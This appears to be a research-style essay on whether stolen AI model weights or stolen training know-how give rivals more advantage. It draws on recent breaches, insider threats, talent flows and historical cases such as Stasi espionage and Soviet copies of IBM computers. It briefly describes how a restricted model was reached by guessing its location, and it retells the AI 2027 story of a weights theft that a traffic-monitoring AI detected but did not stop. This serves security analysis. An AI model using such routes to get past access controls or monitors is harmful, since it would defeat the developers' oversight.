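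The clearest reported use of the information stolen in the Mercor breach was to gain access to a model, not to train one. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a small group, including a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, guessed where the restricted model was online, partly from naming patterns the breach revealed. This let them use the model but didn't give them its weights.

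Mercor's business kept growing after the breach. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. Its revenue for the first half of the year includes almost three months before the breach, so it doesn't clearly show how customers reacted. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic remained among its top customers. They apparently cared more about getting new data than about the risk to their existing data, though they may also have had few other suppliers of that size.

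### What customers' use adds

A developer with many users can see what people want from a model and where it fails. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, can turn its users' data into training tasks. If a programmer rejects the model's change and writes a different one, the company gets a problem that the model couldn't solve and a possible solution. A thief running a stolen copy sees only its own staff's work. That data might be enough for an intelligence service that wants a model suited to its own analysts, but it would help much less in building a better general-purpose model.

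Past conversations are files too, and outsiders may hold some of them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that people at third-party companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations. Resellers of access to Claude already sell their customers' logs. But a rival that obtains a batch of conversations won't get next month's, and it can't test whether the leader's customers prefer a new model.

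Most conversations also have no reliable grade. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Privacy promises can keep companies from using some of the best material, especially from businesses. Customer data probably gives the leader an advantage that theft can't fully remove, but nobody outside the companies has measured its size.

### Rebuilding the system with public tools and AI

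Developers can get much of the software for reinforcement learning without stealing it. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that was built on two existing tools, Harbor and E2B, and created more than 100,000 sandboxes during training and testing. Amazon plans to publish the main parts of Sandman. Running such software well is harder than obtaining it. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories often prefer to train on worked solutions because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

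AI can also write the environments. DeepSeek has agents set up a project inside a sandbox and save a snapshot, which other agents can then train in. An internal platform checks the quality. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys similar methods, including one in which separate agents build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. In another, agents break a working system so that repairing it becomes the task. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers an open-source pipeline, which its developers used to make 1,000 environments for activities such as shopping and travel.

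Generating tasks for AI agents can cost very little. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating tasks for agents that work through a command line. Each method used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is less than 30 cents per environment, compared with at least $200 for a typical commercial task.

These products aren't equivalent. The generated tasks are variations on existing ones in a field where software can check the answers, but a task that depends on a surgeon's judgement would still need a surgeon. *ASTRA* (2026), which also publishes its environments, warns that generating them can still be expensive. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless website imitations people had made by letting AI write the code.

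If a task costs $1,000 and training on it takes $2,400 of compute, making the task free would cut the total cost by less than a third. Cheap environments would help laboratories that are short of data, including China's independent ones, but those laboratories would still need enough chips for the training.

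## Research know-how and whether it is harder to steal than weights

Two developers with the same chips, text and software can still train very different models if one knows better ways to use these resources. Some of that knowledge is techniques a researcher could write down on a page. The rest is tacit, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't fully explain in a document. Anyone who thinks a lead in training capacity lasts has to explain why a rival couldn't learn the techniques in a conversation or hire their inventors.

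### Two ideas that fit on a page

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Its main operation, called attention, lets each token in a text draw on the others:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, and d is the length of a key. The model compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to measure how relevant those tokens are. The softmax function turns the results into shares that add up to one, and the model uses those shares to mix the values. Earlier language models mostly read one token after another. With attention, chips can process all the tokens in a training text at once, which made it practical to train much larger models.

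The second idea is even shorter. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text used to train them. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier DeepMind model and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better with roughly the same compute.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both as algorithmic insights, a category that ranges from a new prompt format to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Google published these two, so rivals got them for free. If Google had kept attention secret, one employee could have leaked it in a few minutes.

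### What makes an insight easy to steal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties, four that affect how hard an insight is to protect and two that affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much someone has to copy | A thief can memorise a formula but not a whole training system |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Engineers across a company may use one small team's technique |
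| Medium | Where it exists | Code, slides, messages or somebody's memory |
| Observability | What outsiders can infer | Users can tell that a model reasons before it answers |
| Transferability | Whether it works elsewhere | A trick for one kind of chip may be useless on another |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Rivals may find it themselves within weeks, or not for years |

Valuable insights can be small, so a company can't assume that its best ideas will be hard to carry away. Outsiders can also learn from published results without seeing the method. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its pretraining results in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The results show rivals that such an improvement in models is possible,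 but not how OpenAI achieved it.

The RAND study drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for relevant cases. They asked which attacks were feasible for adversaries of different strengths, then compared the answers with ratings of the available defences. The final list has 44 attack methods. Six of them are specific to insights, and one of those six is drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation.

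The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planted job applicants and employees who talk too freely. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit a leaked password or a former employee.

Nearly all of these experts specialised in security, and the study lists only one with expertise in AI research. The study is therefore better evidence of how know-how could leak than of how much a rival would gain from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to estimate the damage from any particular theft.

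### A kilobyte against two terabytes

Dean estimates that a spy would have to send out about one kilobyte a month (about 170 words of English) to steal a leading company's important new insights, compared with two terabytes to steal its model. He calls this a difference of around a million times, but by his own figures it is two billion.

Dean defines a serious leak as one kilobyte out of the ten most useful kilobytes of information from the past month. These figures are his assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a rival could do with so little information. Even if the true amount were 1,000 times larger, the secrets would fit in an email. A company can slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data leaves its data centres, but that won't stop an employee from remembering a page of notes. Dean thinks that about 1,000 people at a leading American company had broad access to its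 insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said much the same in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no examples, and he was asking the government for help against industrial espionage.

### Whether secrets are worth 100 times more compute

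Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American companies' algorithmic secrets could easily be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that methods improve roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold one about four. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories could get that far ahead because they had stopped publishing their best work. He also warned that their security was so poor that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

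He correctly expected the next breakthroughs to come from techniques such as reinforcement learning, which soon produced reasoning models. But DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only about four months after OpenAI's first, and published a description of how R1 was trained. Amodei said in 2025 that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, which suggests that it didn't need to steal all of its ideas.

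Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If their methods were also seven months behind, secrets gave American companies an advantage equivalent to having about 1.9 times as much compute, far less than Aschenbrenner's range. His estimate could still be right, because it applied only if the companies kept their secrets. The short lag could mean that rivals rediscovered the important techniques or stole them, as he feared.

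Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide a more direct test. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then split each score into four parts:

log-odds of a correct answer = compute + release date + company + individual model

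The company part shows whether a developer's models consistently do better than their compute and release dates would predict. Microsoft's models did as well as a small developer's would with about 60 times more compute, while the figure for DeepSeek was only 2.3 times. So a company's own methods can matter as much as Aschenbrenner claimed, but the largest differences were among smaller models. For the best models, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

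These estimates don't isolate secret techniques. The company part also includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers, and the data end when reasoning models were still new. Even so, by Mertens and colleagues' figures, a model that answers half the questions correctly would get about 69 per cent right with ten times more compute and 83 per cent with 100 times more.

A large private lead could still emerge. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated a sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining progress since early 2026. If an unpublished technique caused it, OpenAI may have the kind of secret Aschenbrenner had in mind. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so it could apply two years of ordinary research and a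 lot of spare compute all at once.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The two curves show how quickly each company improved, but they don't settle the question because they don't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

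### What the recipient needs

A thief needs compute, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe, and some recipes help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: splitting a model into experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A thief with few chips would then gain much less from the secret than the company that discovered it.

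Even a well-equipped company may take a long time to get the full benefit of an idea. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared companies' scores on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, though Amodei had said early that year that Anthropic was making its own innovations in reasoning. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic knew the basic idea many months before it got comparable gains. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents that helped its researchers, and the scores are too sparse to rule that out.

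Having every internal document doesn't guarantee a good model either. After controlling for company, compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times more efficiently than those near the bottom. Some of those models were probably built for special purposes that the test didn't reward. But developers also have to decide which techniques to combine and when to abandon a training run that is going badly. Documents help with those decisions only if someone has faced the same problem before and recorded what happened.

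### Researchers who change employers

A rival can legally get some of this judgement by hiring the people who have it. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can stop a researcher from handing over particular information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that they don't stop the researcher from taking general skill and expertise to a new employer.

Leading researchers have often moved between AI companies. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In June, Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

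Noam Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a technology-licensing deal that brought him and some of his colleagues back from his start-up, Character.AI. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that he stayed for less than two years and then became OpenAI's head of architecture research. The transformer's design had been public for nine years, so OpenAI presumably wanted his help in finding the next one, which no document at Google could contain.

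Meta provides the best recent test of whether a company can buy know-how. Its Llama 4 model disappointed many people in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

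The team had replaced much of Meta's training system. The Next Web (2026) quotes Wang as saying the team built new infrastructure, a new architecture and new data pipelines in nine months. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the new pretraining method can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta calculated this saving itself, by training a series of small models and extrapolating. Threefold annual progress across the industry would account for part of the gain. The remaining improvement, also roughly threefold, might have come from the new staff, better data or fixing earlier mistakes.

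Muse Spark brought Meta much closer to the leading developers but not past them. Fortune (2026) described it as competitive on many tasks, and Meta admitted that it was weaker at coding and long tasks for AI agents. In July, Fortune reported that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding leaderboard. So hiring probably transferred a lot of capability, but it took nine months, and Meta already had enormous amounts of compute. A rival without that compute would have got much less from the same people.

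Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to follow job moves from 2010 to 2022. By 2022 the top tenth of companies received 73 per cent of AI workers who changed employers, up from 56 per cent in 2010. But companies often fail to keep their advantage in attracting talent. About 27 per cent of the American companies most central to this network lost that status each year, compared with less than 10 per cent in the network for other jobs.

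Companies that became more central also tended to have a slightly higher market value the following year. Market value doesn't show whether they built better AI, and the records stop before the recent competition for researchers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which covers 16,000 American companies up to 2023, found that the productivity gains from hiring AI workers depended on where the workers came from. Companies with few layers of management produced more versatile staff, who passed on more knowledge to their next employer. A laboratory that splits its research into narrow jobs may therefore lose less knowledge when someone leaves.

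### Writing know-how down for AI agents

Tacit knowledge has been hard to steal partly because nobody had written it down. Lohn gives the example of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. A thief with the blueprints would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes teams of engineers with decades of experience. But AI agents work better with plenty of information, so companies are now turning their employees' experience into digital instructions and records. Lohn warns that this increases the share of a company's know-how that hackers can steal.

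An AI laboratory might give its agents notes on why past training runs failed, which experiments aren't worth repeating, and how to recognise a faulty grader. As agents run more experiments, their logs also record what they tried and what happened, including the failed attempts that a weights file leaves out. The notes and logs together could be far larger than Dean's kilobyte, but a thief could use an AI model to search them for the useful parts.

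A small amount of know-how has already leaked through code. Lohn says a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 exposed a routine for sabotaging models that tried to copy its product. A competitor could learn about that defence by reading the code, without persuading an employee to describe it.

Agents can also reveal secrets within the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a laboratory's code might show one team's work to someone who isn't supposed to see it. At the higher security levels they describe, a laboratory would stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. This would protect its secrets but could cut its researchers off from some of the best tools.

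Some judgement will remain unwritten. A log may record that a researcher stopped an experiment, but not why the results looked suspicious. But a company that wants agents to make such decisions has a strong reason to have its researchers explain them, so this protection against theft will probably weaken over time.

### Protecting ideas and protecting files

A company can keep its weights on a limited number of servers and ban copies on laptops, but it can't restrict ideas that researchers need to discuss in the same way. Protecting those ideas also requires protecting the weights, because the weights file reveals some of the model's design.

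| | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Files on known servers | Code, documents, conversations and memories |
| Amount a thief must take, in Dean's estimate | 2 terabytes | 1 kilobyte |
| Main defence | Isolate the servers and limit outgoing data | Divide the knowledge among separate teams |
| Main burden | Secure data centres and restricted access to models | Slower collaboration and limits on employees' lives |

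Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a fictional data researcher, Dr Chen, to show how dividing research knowledge between teams would affect her work. She wants to know how the company's training recipe responds to different kinds of text. At level 3 of RAND's five security levels, someone on the training team sends her a summary that leaves out the recipe itself, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At level 5, the training team works in a separate building and Dr Chen doesn't know who is on it. Employees can't work on insights from home, face travel restrictions, and may live on site.

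Giving fewer people access to secrets makes a leak much less likely. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of staff with access to secrets at a leading American company pass them to a foreign power. If each person's risk is independent, the chance of at least one leaker is more than 99 per cent among 1,000 people, 63 per cent among 200, and 14 per cent among 30. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He also notes that some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour.

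The RAND experts mostly agreed that strict security would be costly and that the threat from strong attackers would sometimes justify it. They disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption for a particular company. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, so separating teams could slow the work that produces new insights.

Aschenbrenner considers security measures that slow research by 10 per cent. Methods that would otherwise improve threefold in a year would then improve about 2.7-fold, and it would take five years to lose six months of progress. The measures are worthwhile if secrecy preserves a six-month lead over a rival, but not if the rival would have found the same techniques within a few weeks.

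## What past technology theft shows about copying and catching up

Researchers know how some past government thefts of technology turned out. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) distinguishes a product from the technology behind it, meaning the know-how to design, build, maintain and use the product. In these terms, a weights file is a product, while much of training capacity is technology. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on Soviet technology policy, suggests that acquiring foreign technology has lasting effects only if the receiving country absorbs it, spreads it beyond one or two showcase sites, and builds on it to make its own advances.

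### East German industrial espionage

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had informants in West German companies and universities. A Stasi database called SIRA recorded the scientific and technical information they sent. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much the spying helped the East German economy.

Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data and method in detail. SIRA lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. The economists matched the most common keywords to 16 industries and could assign 151,627 items this way. About two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

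They then compared each industry's productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital, in the two countries:

change in gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (starting gap) + industry and year effects

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. Glitz and Meyersson counted the items of stolen information that arrived over three years and measured how the gap changed over the next three. A negative ρ means that industries that received more stolen information caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly, than they otherwise would have.

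The economists tested whether the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. They repeated the analysis using only the information expected from informants already active in 1970, whose placement could not have been influenced by the Stasi's later priorities. They also used the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger benefits than the main estimate. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

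In the published version, without the spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. According to the working paper, East German productivity was about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, so without espionage it would have been about 30 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the study's estimate of the total benefit, roughly €10 billion a year. The spying cost far less. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its annual operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks.

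Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. Industries already close to the West German level gained much more from each item. In the working paper, the effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the largest. Engineers in the more advanced industries could presumably make better use of what the spies sent.

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. According to the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information led to about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and a country that can steal an invention may be right not to spend money reinventing it. But East Germany needed its own researchers to go beyond what it had stolen.

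The limits of this strategy are clearest in computers, where the Stasi put most effort. West Germany's computer and electronics industry was about 4.8 times as productive as East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The working paper estimates that without espionage it would have been 6.6 times as productive. So the spies slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but didn't reverse it.

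Glitz and Meyersson considered the programme a success. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, concluded that it was mostly futile as a way to surpass the West and that East Germany should have invested in innovation, Gudrais reports in *The Seductions of Snooping*. They disagree mostly about what East Germany should have expected from the programme. Meyersson himself told *Science*, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

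### Soviet copies of American computers

By the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in computing. Its machines mostly couldn't run each other's programs. Its first attempt at a family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and badly suited to data processing. Soviet officials therefore decided to copy IBM's System/360, a compatible family announced in 1964. They called their version Ryad and persuaded five East European allies to help.

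The Ryad engineers designed machines that executed the same instructions as IBM's, so that they could run IBM's software, but they didn't reproduce IBM's parts. The first models went into production in 1972 and 1973, about eight years after IBM announced the originals. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the programme at least three years late. The Soviet Union had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the CIA expected only a few hundred. Soviet factories lacked good components and modern testing methods. The CIA thought that having an IBM machine to inspect probably helped engineers build a prototype, but that it didn't reduce the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

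Goodman found that the Soviets took as long to copy IBM's System/360 as IBM had taken to develop it, and that the copies were less reliable. IBM announced its next family, the System/370, in 1970. Goodman expected production of the Soviet version to start between 1979 and 1982, which would put it at least as far behind IBM as the first copy had been.

Soviet chipmakers had the same difficulty. In an article on a Tufts University website, the historian Chris Miller describes how Boris Malin, a Soviet exchange student, brought a Texas Instruments chip home from Pennsylvania. The official in charge of microelectronics told him to "copy it one-for-one". But the number of transistors on new chips was doubling about every two years. If a copy took four years to produce, the newest American chip would by then have four times as many transistors. Copying that chip at the same speed would leave the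 Soviet Union just as far behind.

Copying alone does not explain all of this. The Soviet Union was already behind when it chose to copy IBM, and Goodman thought Ryad greatly improved its computing. Japanese companies also built computers based on IBM's designs, with more success. Goodman blamed central planning for much of the Soviet trouble. Factory managers met their targets by producing processors, whether or not customers could use them, and replacing a faulty part could take a year. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US in the Chip Cold War*, Miller adds that American chipmakers had a vast civilian market.

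### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Its design closely followed that of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviets at Los Alamos, had described in detail. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better bomb, but the programme's leaders wanted one they knew would work. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the country one to two years.

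The copied design was already out of date, since the United States had tested more efficient bombs in 1948. That mattered little, because any bomb that could destroy a city was enough to end the American monopoly. But the Soviet Union soon moved on from the copy, and in 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design.

Fuchs couldn't supply the plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium itself. The reactor started only in June 1948. A nuclear programme also needs specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

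The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how much of bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, the kind of unwritten skill that AI researchers also rely on. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

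Later atomic bomb programmes were not much quicker than the first, which suggests that written instructions were not enough. Britain took more than five years, from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that each country had to partly reinvent the bomb, and that the skill could fade if experienced designers retired without training successors. The slow pace is only partial evidence of this reinvention, because Britain and the Soviet Union had less money than the United States and also had to make their own plutonium.

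### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that it has become much harder for countries behind the technological frontier to catch up cheaply in weapons by using what the leaders have already discovered, because weapons are far more complex than they used to be. Many scholars have assumed that countries can catch up cheaply this way.

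In 1906, Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. China, by contrast, struggled to build a fighter to rival the American F-22, despite extensive espionage. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and the early aircraft used Russian engines.

Very small faults can make complex weapons fail, and a copier may not learn from a blueprint how the original designers found and fixed them. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. A fighter with five million lines of code would have almost 30,000 defects at that rate. Finding them takes testing and experience, and they see no shortcut.

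Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019). Other work on the Chinese military gives imitation more credit than the article does. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) says the PLA spends most of its technical effort adopting outside inventions through purchases, reverse engineering and theft. The USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony from 2014, attributes much of the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology. It found that China's own applied research was still too weak to produce modern weapons in most fields.

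Both sides could be right. A copied fighter can make an air force much stronger without matching the best American aircraft. Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China has fitted the J-20 with Chinese engines and flown prototypes of newer combat aircraft, so complexity may have delayed it by a decade or so without stopping it.

### What carries over to stolen weights

In most of these cases, much of the delay came from manufacturing the copy. Stolen weights are already a finished product, so these delays are weak evidence about how long it would take to use the first stolen model, but better evidence about how long it would take to build the next one.

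| Case | What applies to stolen weights | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| East German espionage | Skilled recipients gain most, and theft can displace their own research | Factories had to turn the information into products |
| Soviet computers | Each new generation has to be copied again | The first copy took years to make |
| Soviet atomic bomb | An outdated copy can be good enough | The copier had to make plutonium |
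| Jet fighters | Building a successor takes experience that the product doesn't reveal | The copier had to find and fix faults again |

The closest historical match for stolen weights is IBM's software. Once the Ryad machines worked, their owners could use copies of programs that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars to develop. But according to Goodman, most Ryad installations had too little memory to use many of these programs, and there weren't enough trained people to adapt them. A thief with too few chips would have similar trouble running a large model.

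Quick copying also makes repeated theft more useful than it was for the Soviet Union. Suppose a thief steals the best model every six months while the frontier advances by two points a month. The thief's model would never be more than 12 points behind, even if the thief couldn't train anything. The Soviet Union couldn't keep up with IBM this way because each copy took about eight years. The Stasi's steady supply of information, averaging more than 8,600 items a year, is more like having a spy with lasting access to a laboratory than like a single theft.

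The Soviet record is a poor guide to how far today's imitators will fall behind. Chinese AI companies have paying customers and train their own models, and they have trailed American developers by months rather than most of a decade. They resemble East Germany's stronger industries, which could make good use of stolen information because they were already close to the frontier. But a government that relied entirely on stealing models might let its own research decline, and would then have little to fall back on if the developer improved its security.

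## When the model itself can do AI research

A stolen AI model might do much of the work of designing a better model, whereas the Soviet Union's copies of IBM computers could do little of the work of designing better computers. If the model can think of an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result, the thief gets something like a research team along with the weights. The weights would then contain part of the capacity to train a successor, so it would make less sense to argue about which matters more.

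The thief would still need chips to run the model, carry out its experiments, and train whatever it designs. How much the thief gains therefore depends largely on how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

### The theft that Aschenbrenner feared most

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He worried much more that China would steal a model able to do an AI researcher's job, just as the leading American company was about to automate its own research. China could then automate its research too, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would disappear. He expected automation to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. A lead of a few months could then give one country a decisive military advantage, so both countries would be tempted to skip safety precautions.

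In a similar example, Banerjee supposes that OpenAI has an unreleased model that makes its research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold. He adds that if OpenAI had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief could also get the company's know-how by asking the model about them. Current models probably contain few such secrets, but a company that wants its model to be a good researcher has a reason to train it on them.

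In Banerjee's example, the thief gets the same fivefold gain as OpenAI, but a thief with far fewer chips may not.

### How China steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese officials think they may get only one chance to steal a model, so they must choose between taking Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent, and waiting for a better model.

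In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits to steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps secret in January 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists are better at deciding what to study. With Agent-2, OpenBrain improves its methods three times as fast. In February, China uses an insider's credentials to copy the model in less than two hours, taking about 4 per cent of a three-terabyte file from each of about 25 servers. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer but doesn't prevent the theft.

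The theft helps China less than Aschenbrenner feared. By August DeepCent is running the stolen model and has trained it further, but its research moves at only half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20 per cent. OpenBrain has also built better models since, which make its research 25 times as fast as people could manage alone, compared with ten times for DeepCent's. OpenBrain has tightened its security too, so DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on.

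DeepCent is only two months behind by then, down from six, but OpenBrain now makes far more progress in a month. Its AI speeds up research tenfold in June and 25-fold in August, so two months of its work on methods equals between 20 and 50 months at the old pace. A rival can therefore be fewer months behind than before and still have a much worse model.

*AI 2027* is a forecast. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the single most likely year for such powerful AI, but that it was more likely to come after 2027. *AI 2027* also gives DeepCent half as much compute as OpenBrain, but a real thief could easily have less.

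### A thief with a tenth of the chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model progress in AI methods as the product of two inputs, research labour and compute for experiments:

speed of progress = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is how good current methods are, K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labour. F combines K and L into a measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as methods improve, λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once, and θ is a constant.

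Once a model can do a researcher's job, the number of researchers, L, is the number of humans plus the number of copies of the model. Better methods reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Those copies then find even better methods, and this feedback loop could lead to an intelligence explosion.

Suppose the leader and the thief each employ 1,000 researchers. The leader can run 100,000 copies of a model, each as productive as one researcher. The thief has a tenth of the leader's chips, so it can run 10,000 copies and a tenth as many experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and no effort is wasted (λ = 1), then:

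research effort = √(K × L)

If the leader's research speed with only its human staff is 100, the thief's speed before the theft is 32. With the stolen model, the thief's speed rises to 105, while the leader reaches about 1,000 using the same model. The theft makes the thief more than three times as fast as it was, and slightly faster than the leader was with only its human staff, but about a tenth as fast as the leader is now.

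A thief with the same chips but only 100 researchers would start at a speed of 10 and reach about 100. Having ten times as many researchers made a thief about three times as fast before the theft, but makes a difference of only about 5 per cent afterwards. Copying such a model would copy most of what a research team contributes, though it would not relieve the shortage of chips. This weakens the case that a team's skill protects a lead.

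Large research efforts probably waste some work through duplication, which helps the smaller side. If doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 40 per cent (λ = 0.5), the thief moves at about a third of the leader's speed instead of a tenth. But the theft then makes the thief only 1.8 times as fast as it was before.

Today's models still need people to direct them, so suppose instead that AI assistants make each of the leader's researchers ten times as productive. By the lower of the earlier estimates, 1,000 recent chips could run about 19,000 agents, or 19 for each of the thief's 1,000 researchers. The thief might therefore be able to give its staff as much help as the leader does. It would then work about three times as fast as before and about a third as fast as the leader, held back only because it could run fewer experiments.

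### When researchers can't replace experiments

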